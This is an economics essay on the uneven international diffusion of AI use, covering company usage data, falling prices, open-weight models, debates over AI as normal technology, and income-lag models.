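Low-use countries do not seem to be catching up. In January, Anthropic reported that income per person was still a good explanation for the uneven use of Claude across countries. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that the top 20 countries' share of the sum of all countries' per-person use, with each country counted equally, had risen from 45 to 48 percent. The Gini coefficient for countries also rose slightly between August 2025 and February 2026.

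American states, by contrast, converged over the same six months. The five states with the highest use per person accounted for 24 percent of the equivalent US total, down from 30 percent. But convergence slowed, and Anthropic now expects use per person to take five to nine years to become roughly equal across states, up from its earlier estimate of two to five.

A three-point rise is weak evidence of divergence between countries, because the February data cover a single week. Students in some countries were on winter break that week, which helps explain why the share of conversations about coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent. Holidays could also have shifted the countries' shares. Still, there is no sign in the figures that the gap is closing. In mid-2026 Australia led the index, with more than six times the use expected for its population (Tarre 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per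 capita, Anthropic says*).

### What people in low-use countries do with Claude

People in low-use countries use Claude for a narrower range of work. Anthropic found in 2025 that coding made up over half of use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. People in low-use countries were also more likely to hand Claude a whole task instead of collaborating on it, even after Anthropic adjusted for the mix of tasks. In Australia, by contrast, Tarre reports that 54.5 percent of use was collaborative, compared with 51.4 percent globally.

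One likely reason is that Claude's first users everywhere tended to be technical people with demanding work. Anthropic suggests that such people still dominate in poorer countries, while richer countries have also gained users with simpler requests, such as recipes and sports scores. If so, average use per user could fall in a poor country as more people take up AI, even if no existing user cuts back. A widening gap in use per user might then be a side effect of successful diffusion.

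Claude may also be able to do a larger share of workers' tasks in poorer countries. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and asked what share of their work AI could already do entirely on its own. The average answer was about 10 percentage points lower in high-income countries. The sample is far from representative, since about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematical jobs and only 12 percent were women.

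Experienced users may also get more out of AI. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 4 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude, than newer users with similar tasks, models and countries. If people get better at using AI through practice, countries that adopt it late will at first get less out of each conversation. But people who found Claude useless have presumably stopped using it, which would also make long-term users look more successful.

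### What OpenAI's country data show

OpenAI's data are more encouraging. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues estimated in *How People Use ChatGPT* that around 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and found faster growth in lower-income countries. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), the number of weekly users has grown fastest relative to July 2023 in countries with low scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Both findings concern growth in the number of users from a low starting point, not how much each person uses ChatGPT.

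In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) said the adoption gap was closing, based on a map of how 144 countries' ranks in messages per person had changed between the first and second quarters of 2026. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most. But ranks cannot show whether a gap is closing. If people in a leading country go from 100 messages each to 200, while those in a country near the bottom go from 10 to 15, the second country may overtake several neighbours and still fall further behind the leader in both absolute and relative terms. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October with messages up to September, also presents global use as a ranking.

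OpenAI's data on individual users are better evidence that some of the gap may be temporary. Six months after signing up, people sent 50 percent more messages a day than they had at first, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Countries where ChatGPT has spread recently have a larger share of new users, so their average use per user should rise as those users gain experience. But people in richer countries will also keep finding new uses, and the data do not show whether new users in poor countries increase their use as quickly.

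### Who is missing from the company data

Both companies' country comparisons leave out much of the heaviest use. OpenAI counts only messages from individual accounts, not from corporate accounts or Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic's index covers Claude.ai but not the API. Since companies in rich countries probably account for most of the missing use, both datasets are likely to understate the gap in use between rich and poor countries.

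Work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent of consumer ChatGPT requests, according to OpenAI figures reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). People could still be using AI at work as much as before, or more, if they are adding personal uses faster than professional ones or moving their work to company accounts and agents.

Other omissions make AI use in poor countries look lower than it is. In February 2026 OpenAI listed Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as countries where it does not operate. OpenAI (2026) also excludes people who give their age as under 18 and people who do not let OpenAI train on their conversations. The age limit probably removes more use in poor countries, where populations are younger. Neither company can see how much people use rival products such as DeepSeek, which is more popular in Africa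 than in most other regions.

### Heavy users and the price of a subscription

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures how deeply people use AI by counting reasoning tokens per user among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. Across more than 70 countries, subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens each as those in the lagging ones. The leading countries were Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam.

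Differences between individuals were larger. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber on the same plan. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber.

We can't conclude that people in Pakistan generally use AI more intensively than people in richer countries. OpenAI notes that $20 is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so people who pay it there may be unusually intensive users. The next table compares the price with approximate output per person in 2024, a common stand-in for average income.

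| Country | Income per person per year | Subscription as share of income | Price that would take the same share of American income |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $85,000 | 0.3% | $20 a month |
| India | $2,700 | 9% | $630 a month |
| Pakistan | $1,500 | 16% | $1,130 a month |

An American who had to pay over $1,000 a month for a chatbot would probably subscribe only if it earned back the money, and the same must be true of many subscribers in Pakistan. The table also understates the burden for most people, because output per person is higher than what a typical household has available to spend. OpenAI offers a free plan and a cheaper plan, Go, but its comparison of reasoning tokens covers only Plus.

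The Plus figures still help explain the gap. People in poor countries who can pay for a good model, and have work for it, use it at least as much as subscribers elsewhere, so lack of interest or ability among users is unlikely to be the main problem. Poor countries lack large numbers of such people. If one adult in ten subscribed in a rich country and one in 200 in a poor one, paid use per person would differ twentyfold even if every subscriber used the same amount.

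Differences between countries also depend on what people use AI for. Users in Singapore, which leads in coding, send on average more than three times as many coding messages as users in a typical country. For finding information and making images or other media, the leading countries are only 46 percent ahead. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI cannot see people's use of other models, and that heavy use of reasoning does not prove higher productivity. Both objections are fair. On the first, a Singaporean programmer who works mostly with Claude would look like a light user in OpenAI's data.

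### How deeply firms use AI

Even in rich countries, far more people have tried AI at work than use it regularly. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), Gallup found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16 percent used it daily, or about three in ten of those users.

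Official statistics also suggest that firms in richer countries are more likely to use AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The share ranged from 42 percent in Denmark, one of the richest members, to 5 percent in Romania, one of the poorer ones.

Few developing economies publish comparable figures. The World Bank's Enterprise Surveys cover many of these countries, but surveys of the same country are usually years apart, which is too infrequent to track a technology that changes every few months.

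Depth of use can differ widely even among companies that pay for the same models. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers each month by the number of tokens the models write per active user. In January 2026, the top tenth of companies generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as the middle tenth. By June, the ratio had risen to 8.3. Ranking companies this way guarantees some gap between the top and the middle, but it doesn't explain why the gap tripled in five months.

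Agents seem to be the main reason. Codex accounted for 64 percent of the tokens that business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT in June. Growth at typical companies was modest over the past year, and OpenAI infers that many still use simple chat assistants. An earlier OpenAI report found that 14 percent of monthly users with paid corporate accounts had never used a reasoning model.

OpenAI does not show where the top companies are. Tech.eu's *UK and Germany among countries with highest ChatGPT enterprise customers, says OpenAI* (2025) names two rich countries as leading markets outside the United States, but OpenAI published only selected figures, and large economies have more customers. If the companies that use AI most intensively are mostly in rich countries, as seems likely, agents could widen the gap between countries very quickly without changing the share of people who use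 AI.

### Whether the gap in use exceeds the gap in users

We can combine Anthropic's and Microsoft's figures to estimate how much more the average user in the North does with AI. If income per person is five to ten times as high in the North as in the South, the relationship Anthropic found between income and Claude use implies that Claude use per person is 3.1 to 5.0 times as high. People in the North are 1.8 times as likely to use AI, so the average user there would use it 1.7 to 2.8 times as much as the average user in the South.

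The calculation assumes that Claude is equally popular among AI users in both groups. If users in the North are twice as likely to choose Claude, the estimate falls to between 0.9 and 1.4, which is compatible with no difference. The same happens if Microsoft undercounts users by half in the North but not in the South. But the calculation leaves out company accounts, APIs and agents, and including them would probably raise the estimate considerably.

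The gap in total use per person is therefore probably larger than the gap in user numbers, as it was for the internet. The main reasons are that paid plans are expensive relative to incomes in poor countries, and that heavy use increasingly comes from companies running agents. The direction of this conclusion is fairly firm, but the size of the gap is uncertain. For chatbots alone, the difference per user appears smaller than the sixfold difference in mobile data per subscription. OpenAI and Anthropic could test the conclusion by publishing tokens per person for each country, including tokens used by companies and agents.

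## What could make AI spread faster or slower than earlier technologies

AI reached most of the world within weeks, yet people and firms in rich countries use far more of it. Whether that gap lasts depends partly on whether the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies also slow AI. AI needs much less new construction than electricity did, and its price is falling exceptionally fast. But firms still need skilled people to use it well, and many will have to reorganise their work.

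### Delivery over existing phones and networks

In the 1990s, a household needed a computer, a phone line and a dial-up subscription to use the internet. AI could spread faster because many people already have the devices and connections they need to use it. When a developer puts a better model behind an existing website, everyone online can try it the same day.

Existing networks helped some earlier products spread too. WIPO cites a study of 31 electrical household goods that went on sale in the United States between 1923 and 1996. By the 1980s, such goods spread from a few homes to nearly all homes in about half the time they had taken in the middle of the century. This was partly because incomes rose and partly because radios and televisions could use broadcast networks that already existed or were quick to build. Electric cars, by contrast, needed new charging points and stronger grids.

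ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. They argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because two months is too short for people to change how they work. Computers and the internet spread slowly enough that people could learn to use them at work or at a friend's house while prices came down, whereas people get access to AI long before they have worked out what to do with it.

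### Falling prices

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

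The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI's price has fallen 54 times as fast as the price of electricity did in the century up to 1973. If they are comparing proportional rates, as seems likely from the numbers, the price of electricity fell by about 5 percent a year.

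Such fast price declines could greatly shorten the delays that come from low income. Suppose people start using a service once its price falls to a certain share of their income. Average income is about 57 times as high in the United States as in Pakistan, so the price has to fall a further 57-fold before Pakistanis start. That takes 1.6 years if the price falls 13-fold a year, and 2.6 years if it falls 4.7-fold a year. At the rate electricity's price fell, it would take about 85 years.

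Prices have fallen more slowly by other measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, which would make the delay between 1.8 and 2.5 years. The average price that American businesses pay has fallen more slowly still, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September, according to data from the spending platform Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). That is a rate of about threefold a year, measured from a peak. Businesses can spend the savings on better models or longer tasks, so what they pay need not fall as fast as the price of last year's performance. Some of the decline may also come from developers selling below cost to win customers.

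Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily narrow the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use it. If the price halves everywhere and everyone uses twice as much, the ratio between them stays the same. The gap narrows only if lower prices bring in people who could not afford AI at all, or if users in rich countries run out of uses for it. Phones and data plans, which people also need to use AI, are not getting cheaper nearly as fast as AI itself.

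### Open-weight models and DeepSeek in Africa

Seed companies bred hybrid corn for one region at a time, starting where they expected the most profit. With open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, users depend less on where the supplier chooses to sell. A programmer in Kampala can adapt one to local needs even if its developer sees no market in Uganda.

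The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known example. In 2025 it released a model that could compete with the leading American ones, under a licence that lets anyone inspect, change and build on it. It also offered a completely free chatbot. Microsoft says DeepSeek is popular in Africa partly because users don't need a credit card, and partly because Huawei and other Chinese firms promoted it there and worked with telecoms companies. Few people use it in Israel or South Korea, where other services already met their needs.

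Microsoft's country figures suggest that DeepSeek changed which chatbot Africans use more than how many Africans use one. Between the first and second halves of 2025, the share of working-age people using AI grew by 8 percent worldwide. It grew by only 4 percent in Kenya, from 7.8 to 8.1 percent, and by 7 percent in Nigeria and eleven other West African countries, from 8.7 to 9.3 percent. Microsoft gives identical figures for those twelve countries. Growth might have been even slower without DeepSeek, and the estimates probably miss some use on phones.

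Open weights may matter more to developers than to people who only want a chatbot. Ernest Mwebaze built Sunflower, which gives Ugandan farmers weather updates and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. He tested Chinese and American models and chose Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to adapt. In Kenya, Sentai Simons used a Chinese model to build JibuDocs, which turns paper legal records into searchable databases. He spent about $25,000 and estimates that a commercial service such as Claude would have cost more than $1 million. Both cases appear in Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026).

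Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an obvious interest in such stories, and Simons's $1 million is his own guess. However, *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report published on allAfrica, also describes Chinese models gaining ground among African firms. The shift extends beyond Africa. Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) cites a New York Times analysis which found that Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter, a platform that offers about 400 models, rose from less than a quarter to roughly half in a year.

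Downloading an open model is free, but running it takes chips, and Kenya has few suitable ones. In 2025 the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A small firm with one good computer can therefore run AI roughly as capable as the previous year's best, but a firm that wants to run thousands of agents needs a data centre. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) writes that African developers choose models on practical grounds, such as affordability, access and agency. She argues that Washington is focused on racing China to the frontier and is missing a second race over diffusion.

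### Using AI to introduce AI

AI can do some of the work that its own adoption requires, unlike the dynamo, which could not redesign the factories that installed it. Sunflower answers farmers in their own languages, JibuDocs converts paper records into a form software can read, and a chatbot can teach beginners to use it.

AI can also help firms replace old software that often makes it hard to adopt anything new. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into a different programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer,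 backed by a team, did most of the work. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, and that the AI bill was about $120,000.

These projects had unusually expert supervisors, since Anthropic owns Bun and Microsoft owns GitHub. A regional bank whose staff no longer fully understand its payroll system would have a harder time. The saving also depends on wages. AI costs about the same everywhere, so a $120,000 bill looks small next to the salaries of an American team but could exceed those of a team in a low-wage country.

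### Electricity, connectivity and language

AI can't spread over existing networks in places that lack them. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people, half the world, lack the basics for using AI, such as electricity, an internet connection and digital skills. According to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, some 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are offline. The region has 18 percent of the world's people but only 0.6 percent of global data-centre capacity, and only 5 percent of its data centres are ready for AI.

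The shortage of data centres is probably the smaller problem for now, because users can get answers from a server on another continent within seconds. The shortage matters more to firms that want to run their own models or keep their data in the country. The World Bank argues that small AI tools built for a single task can help teachers, farmers and health workers even where bandwidth and computing power are scarce.

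Language is a newer kind of obstacle, since earlier technologies such as tractors work equally well whatever language their users speak. Microsoft found that people use AI less in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text for training models, even after it adjusted for income and internet access.

South Korea shows how quickly AI can overcome a language barrier. GPT-3.5, once the best model on ChatGPT's free plan, scored 16 on the Korean university entrance exam. GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The number of AI users in the country grew by more than 80 percent between October 2024 and late 2025, compared with 35 percent worldwide. Microsoft also credits new government policies and a craze for AI-generated pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, so we cannot tell how much of the growth came from better Korean. Progress may be slower in languages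 such as Chichewa and Lao, for which developers have far less text and far fewer paying customers.

### Skills, management and paper records

A firm that adopts AI needs people who know which tasks to give it and can tell when it has made a mistake. According to the World Bank, about 23 percent of formal firms in India say they use some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, and the gap is wider for advanced uses. The exact ratio is unreliable because the Census Bureau puts the American share at about a quarter and the Indian figure leaves out informal businesses. The wider gap for advanced uses is more informative, and it fits older theories that technologies designed for skilled workers and well-equipped firms yield less in countries with fewer of either.

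Many firms in poor countries also have little digital information for AI to work with. An AI agent can check a company's unpaid invoices in minutes if they are in a database, but not if they exist only on paper. Firms that adopted computers had the same problem and had to pay people to type in their files. AI can now read scanned documents, which makes digitizing records much cheaper, but it can't read information that nobody wrote down, such as debts that a shopkeeper tracks from memory.

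### Regulation and trust

Regulation can speed up a technology's spread as well as slow it down. WIPO cites vehicle inspections and aviation certificates, which helped reassure people about unfamiliar machines. Many countries have yet to settle comparable rules for AI, and in professions such as medicine the existing rules encourage caution. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American Medical Association surveys in which 11 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023 and 12 percent in 2024. They attribute the caution partly to malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices.

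Microsoft argues that trust helps explain why the United Arab Emirates leads the world in AI use. In a 2025 survey, about 67 percent of people there trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. The country appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. But Western Europeans trust AI no more than Americans do, and Norway, Ireland, France and Spain ranked third to sixth in AI use in late 2025. Using AI may also build trust, because people who find it helpful have a reason to trust it. Low trust does not seem to stop large numbers of people from trying AI, though it could keep hospitals and banks from relying on it.

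### Reorganising the factory and the office

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David asked why factories took so long to benefit from electricity. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine.

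The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Most owners waited because their old factories still worked well enough that replacing them did not pay. Growing industries that needed new factories anyway made the switch sooner.

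Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* why such a change can look like failure at first. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day, and it moves five of them to redesigning the work around a new technology. Measured output per worker falls by 5 percent, because statisticians count the five workers' time but not the better methods they are developing. If all 100 later make 1.1 units each, measured productivity jumps and overstates the technology's contribution. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that American productivity in 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level when such hidden investment related to computers and software is included.

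A firm that buys chatbot accounts for its staff but keeps every form and approval step is like a factory that installed one large electric motor and kept its old layout. But we can't use the J-curve to predict whether AI will eventually raise productivity, because weak productivity figures in the early years are consistent with both a technology that firms are still learning to use and one that is not very useful.

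It is also unclear which countries' firms will reorganise around AI sooner. Countries with few large, established firms have fewer existing systems to replace, and new companies can build their work around AI from the start. But firms must pay to redesign work before they earn anything from it, and firms in poor countries find it harder to borrow.

### The "normal technology" dispute

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades. They separate four steps: developers improve a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model does little to speed up the last step. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of keeping it.

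Others expect AI to get around such bottlenecks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies could take on AI agents much as they take on remote employees. An agent would read the same messages and use the same software as other staff, so the company would need to change very little. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes AI that takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the assumptions behind the two views, examines whether developers could build such systems in a laboratory. If AI has to learn from real work, slow adoption would also slow its development.

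Software is a good test because programmers took up AI early and face few regulations. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more software releases. They argue that AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result.

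The gain could be so modest because coding takes up only part of developers' time. If that share is s and AI makes coding instantaneous, the same people can finish 1/(1 − s) times as much work. A 30 percent gain corresponds to a share of 23 percent, well within the 9 to 61 percent that earlier studies found. At that share, even perfect coding agents would add little more unless AI also took over much of the deciding and checking.

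Other evidence supports this. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on the essay, notes that 40 percent of American adults used AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The share of users has since passed 60 percent, so the share of hours has probably risen too. More recently, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reports that Epoch tested six leading models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees.

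The best evidence for fast diffusion is how abruptly programmers changed their habits. *November Inflection*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes the effect of the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in late 2025. It quotes Adam Tornhill, a programmer who stopped writing code by hand around that time after almost four decades and has directed agents since. The Bun and GitHub projects, which compressed months or years of work, followed in 2026.

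In a second example, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the low use of reasoning models as evidence of slow diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced these models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But their use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. OpenAI removed the need to choose a model for users in every country with a single update, whereas each factory owner had to rearrange his own machines.

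Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forming new habits is the easy part, and that society can choose to make people legally accountable for AI's work, however capable AI becomes. Some commentators object that paying people to supervise AI will be too expensive. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay understates how much AI could change human life. Alexander sees self-improving AI as the main point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement would not remove obstacles outside the technology, but they concede that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

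The evidence so far suggests that AI is quickly changing how individuals work and more slowly changing what organisations produce. But a 30 percent rise in releases is a large gain for such a new technology, and it comes from agents that will improve. It therefore seems safer to claim that effects will lag well behind capabilities than that they will take decades.

Whether reorganisation remains the bottleneck also affects which countries fall behind, though rich countries have the advantage either way. If it does, countries with skilled managers and digitised firms will use AI most intensively, as they did computers. If AI agents can supply management skills, a shortage of managers will matter less, and the ability to pay for computing power will matter more.

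### AI compared with electricity, computers and 4G

The lags for the three older technologies are WIPO's averages.

| | Electricity | Personal computers | 4G | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 49 years | 14 years | 2 years | Days for a chatbot, longer for the best models where people can't afford them |
| Complementary inputs | Power stations, wiring and motors | Electricity, software and trained users | Upgraded masts and compatible phones | Electricity, a device, internet access and a supported language; for firms, also skills and digital records |
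| Running cost | Metered, and fell slowly for a century | Low after a large initial purchase | A regular data plan | Free for light use, but rises with heavy use; the price of a given performance falls about 13-fold a year |
| Reorganisation | Redesigned factories, over decades | New procedures and training, over years | Little for people who already had mobile internet | Little for individuals, potentially a great deal for firms |

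The evidence strongly suggests that AI will arrive faster than earlier technologies did. Even 4G needed engineers to upgrade masts in every country, while people who are already online can try a new chatbot immediately. Open-weight models give small firms access to AI about a year behind the frontier, and because prices are falling, low income delays access to a given level of performance by a few years at most. The main exception is the large number of people who are still offline.

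The evidence tentatively suggests that rich countries will keep using AI more intensively than poor ones, as they have with computers. Heavy use costs money every month, skills and digital records are scarce in poor countries, and AI saves less money where wages are low. The main reason to expect a smaller gap is that AI can do some of the translation, training and programming that its adoption requires. So far the evidence for this comes mostly from a few African start-ups and software companies in rich countries.

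## What a lag costs when the technology keeps improving

Most people online will probably get each new level of AI within a few years of its appearance, far sooner than their countries got electricity or computers. A three-year lag matters little when the frontier moves slowly, because the country misses only three years of slow growth. If AI speeds up growth at the frontier, the same lag will leave the country further behind. The model that Comin and Mestieri used for the last two centuries can show how much further.

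### The income-ratio formula

Once growth has settled down, Comin and Mestieri's model gives a country's productivity in year t as:

productivity = c × I × e^(f × (t − D))

Here I is the country's intensity of use, D is its adoption lag in years, f is the growth rate of productivity at the frontier, and c is a constant all countries share. A country with a ten-year lag has the frontier's productivity from ten years ago, scaled by its intensity of use.

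Because more productive economies also have more equipment, income is proportional to productivity raised to the power 1/(1 − α), where 1 − α is labour's share of income, or 0.7. For the same reason, income at the frontier grows at a rate of g = f/0.7. When we divide a leading country's income by a follower's, c and t cancel out:

income ratio = e^(g × D + i/0.7)

In this formula, D is the difference between the two countries' lags, and i is the difference between the logarithms of their intensities. The formula doesn't divide the lag by 0.7 because g already includes the extra equipment. The ratio doesn't depend on t, so it stays constant and both countries grow at the same rate.

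This formula puts Western incomes in 1820 at about 2.5 times those elsewhere, with growth of 0.2 percent a year. If we raise growth to 2 percent and change nothing else, the ratio more than doubles to 5.5, much as it did in the historical simulation when lags and intensity stayed fixed. If the model is right, faster growth at the frontier has therefore made the income gap from an existing lag much wider at least once before.

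### What a short lag would cost

The next table applies the formula to three possible growth rates. Each number is the leader's income divided by the follower's. These are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Income growth at the frontier | Three-month lag | One-year lag | Three-year lag | Three-year lag and half the intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| 10% a year | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
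| 30% a year | 1.08 | 1.35 | 2.5 | 6.6 |

If the follower lags by three years, the leader is 6 percent richer at 2 percent growth, 35 percent richer at 10 percent, and about 2.5 times as rich at 30 percent. These figures use continuous compounding, and with annual compounding the last ratio is 2.2.

Halving how intensively a country uses technology multiplies the income ratio by 2.7, whatever the growth rate. A lag would have to last 50 years to have the same effect at 2 percent growth, ten years at 10 percent, and a little over three years at 30 percent. So if growth stays near its present rate, poor countries lose far more income by using technologies less than by getting them a few years late, but with very fast growth the two losses become comparable.

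Even with a higher ratio, people in the follower country would become much richer than they had ever been, although the lag would leave them much further behind the leader. At 30 percent growth, their incomes would double every 2.3 years, and in three years they would be as rich as people in the leading country are now.

### Limits of the calculation

The formula gives only the eventual income gap, which takes time to open. If growth in the leading country jumps from 2 to 30 percent and the follower makes the same jump three years later, the leader starts out 6 percent richer, becomes about 2.5 times as rich as the follower over those three years, and then keeps that advantage. In practice the change would be more gradual, and if growth at the frontier slowed again after a year or two, the full gap would never open.

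The calculation also uses the same lag for every technology. An AI model might reach a country in three months, while the factories, robots and medicines that AI helps to design might take many years. An economy could hardly keep growing by 30 percent a year without producing many more physical goods, so the lag for those goods might matter more than the lag for AI. At 10 percent annual growth, a ten-year lag would make the leader 2.7 times as rich as the follower.

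By the same reasoning, the gap could be smaller. If 8 points of a 10 percent growth rate came from AI with a three-month lag, and the other 2 points from technologies with a three-year lag, the leader would be only about 8 percent richer.

Finally, Comin and Mestieri take the frontier's growth rate as given and assume that all countries eventually grow at that rate. If very fast growth depends on building data centres and robots, a country that cannot pay for them might grow more slowly permanently. The income gap would then keep widening, and the formula would understate it.

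### Old and new vintages of AI

Chatbots reached almost every country within days, but D in the formula is the age of the best vintage in use, and that vintage can be much older than the frontier model. People may lack the best model because its developer has not released it, they do not qualify for access, or it costs too much.

Governments can create such a lag overnight. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for everyone to comply. Its other models remained available. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the technique had revealed only minor,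 already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a group of "trusted" American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the group was expected to include more than 100 companies and institutions. In November, Anthropic offered a later version, Mythos 5.2, to American public-sector security teams it had verified (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

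Mythos 5 and Fable 5 run on the same underlying model, though, so Mythos is not a newer vintage. It has fewer safeguards, so someone who has only Fable is behind in cybersecurity, where the safeguards apply most, but not necessarily in accounting or medicine. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, is a clearer case of a vintage lag. Anthropic had already given that model to selected organisations when it released the lower-scoring Opus 4.7 to the public in April.

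### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

Open-weight models limit how far behind anyone has to be, because people with enough computing power can download them whatever the developers of closed models decide. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the dates when leading open-weight models and publicly available closed models first reached the same scores. Epoch AI (2026) made a similar comparison with its own capabilities index, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate results for cybersecurity. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have also tested the gap. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK AISI findings.

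| Models compared with the frontier | Abilities tested | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (Chinese) | General | 93 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | General | 177 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| GLM-5.3, open-weight (Chinese) | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Best open-weight models | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | Semafor, August 2026 |
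| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, open-weight (Chinese) | Five fields, including mathematics and software | 8 months | CAISI, May 2026 |
| Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI also used private tests, which developers cannot prepare for as easily. V4 Pro solved 74 percent of the tasks on a well-known public software test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On CAISI's private test, which requires translating programs into another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. Private tests probably resemble the unfamiliar problems that firms face more closely, so the longer lags in the table seem more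 relevant to productivity.

The lag also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In that case, every lag in the table would be longer if counted from invention instead of release.

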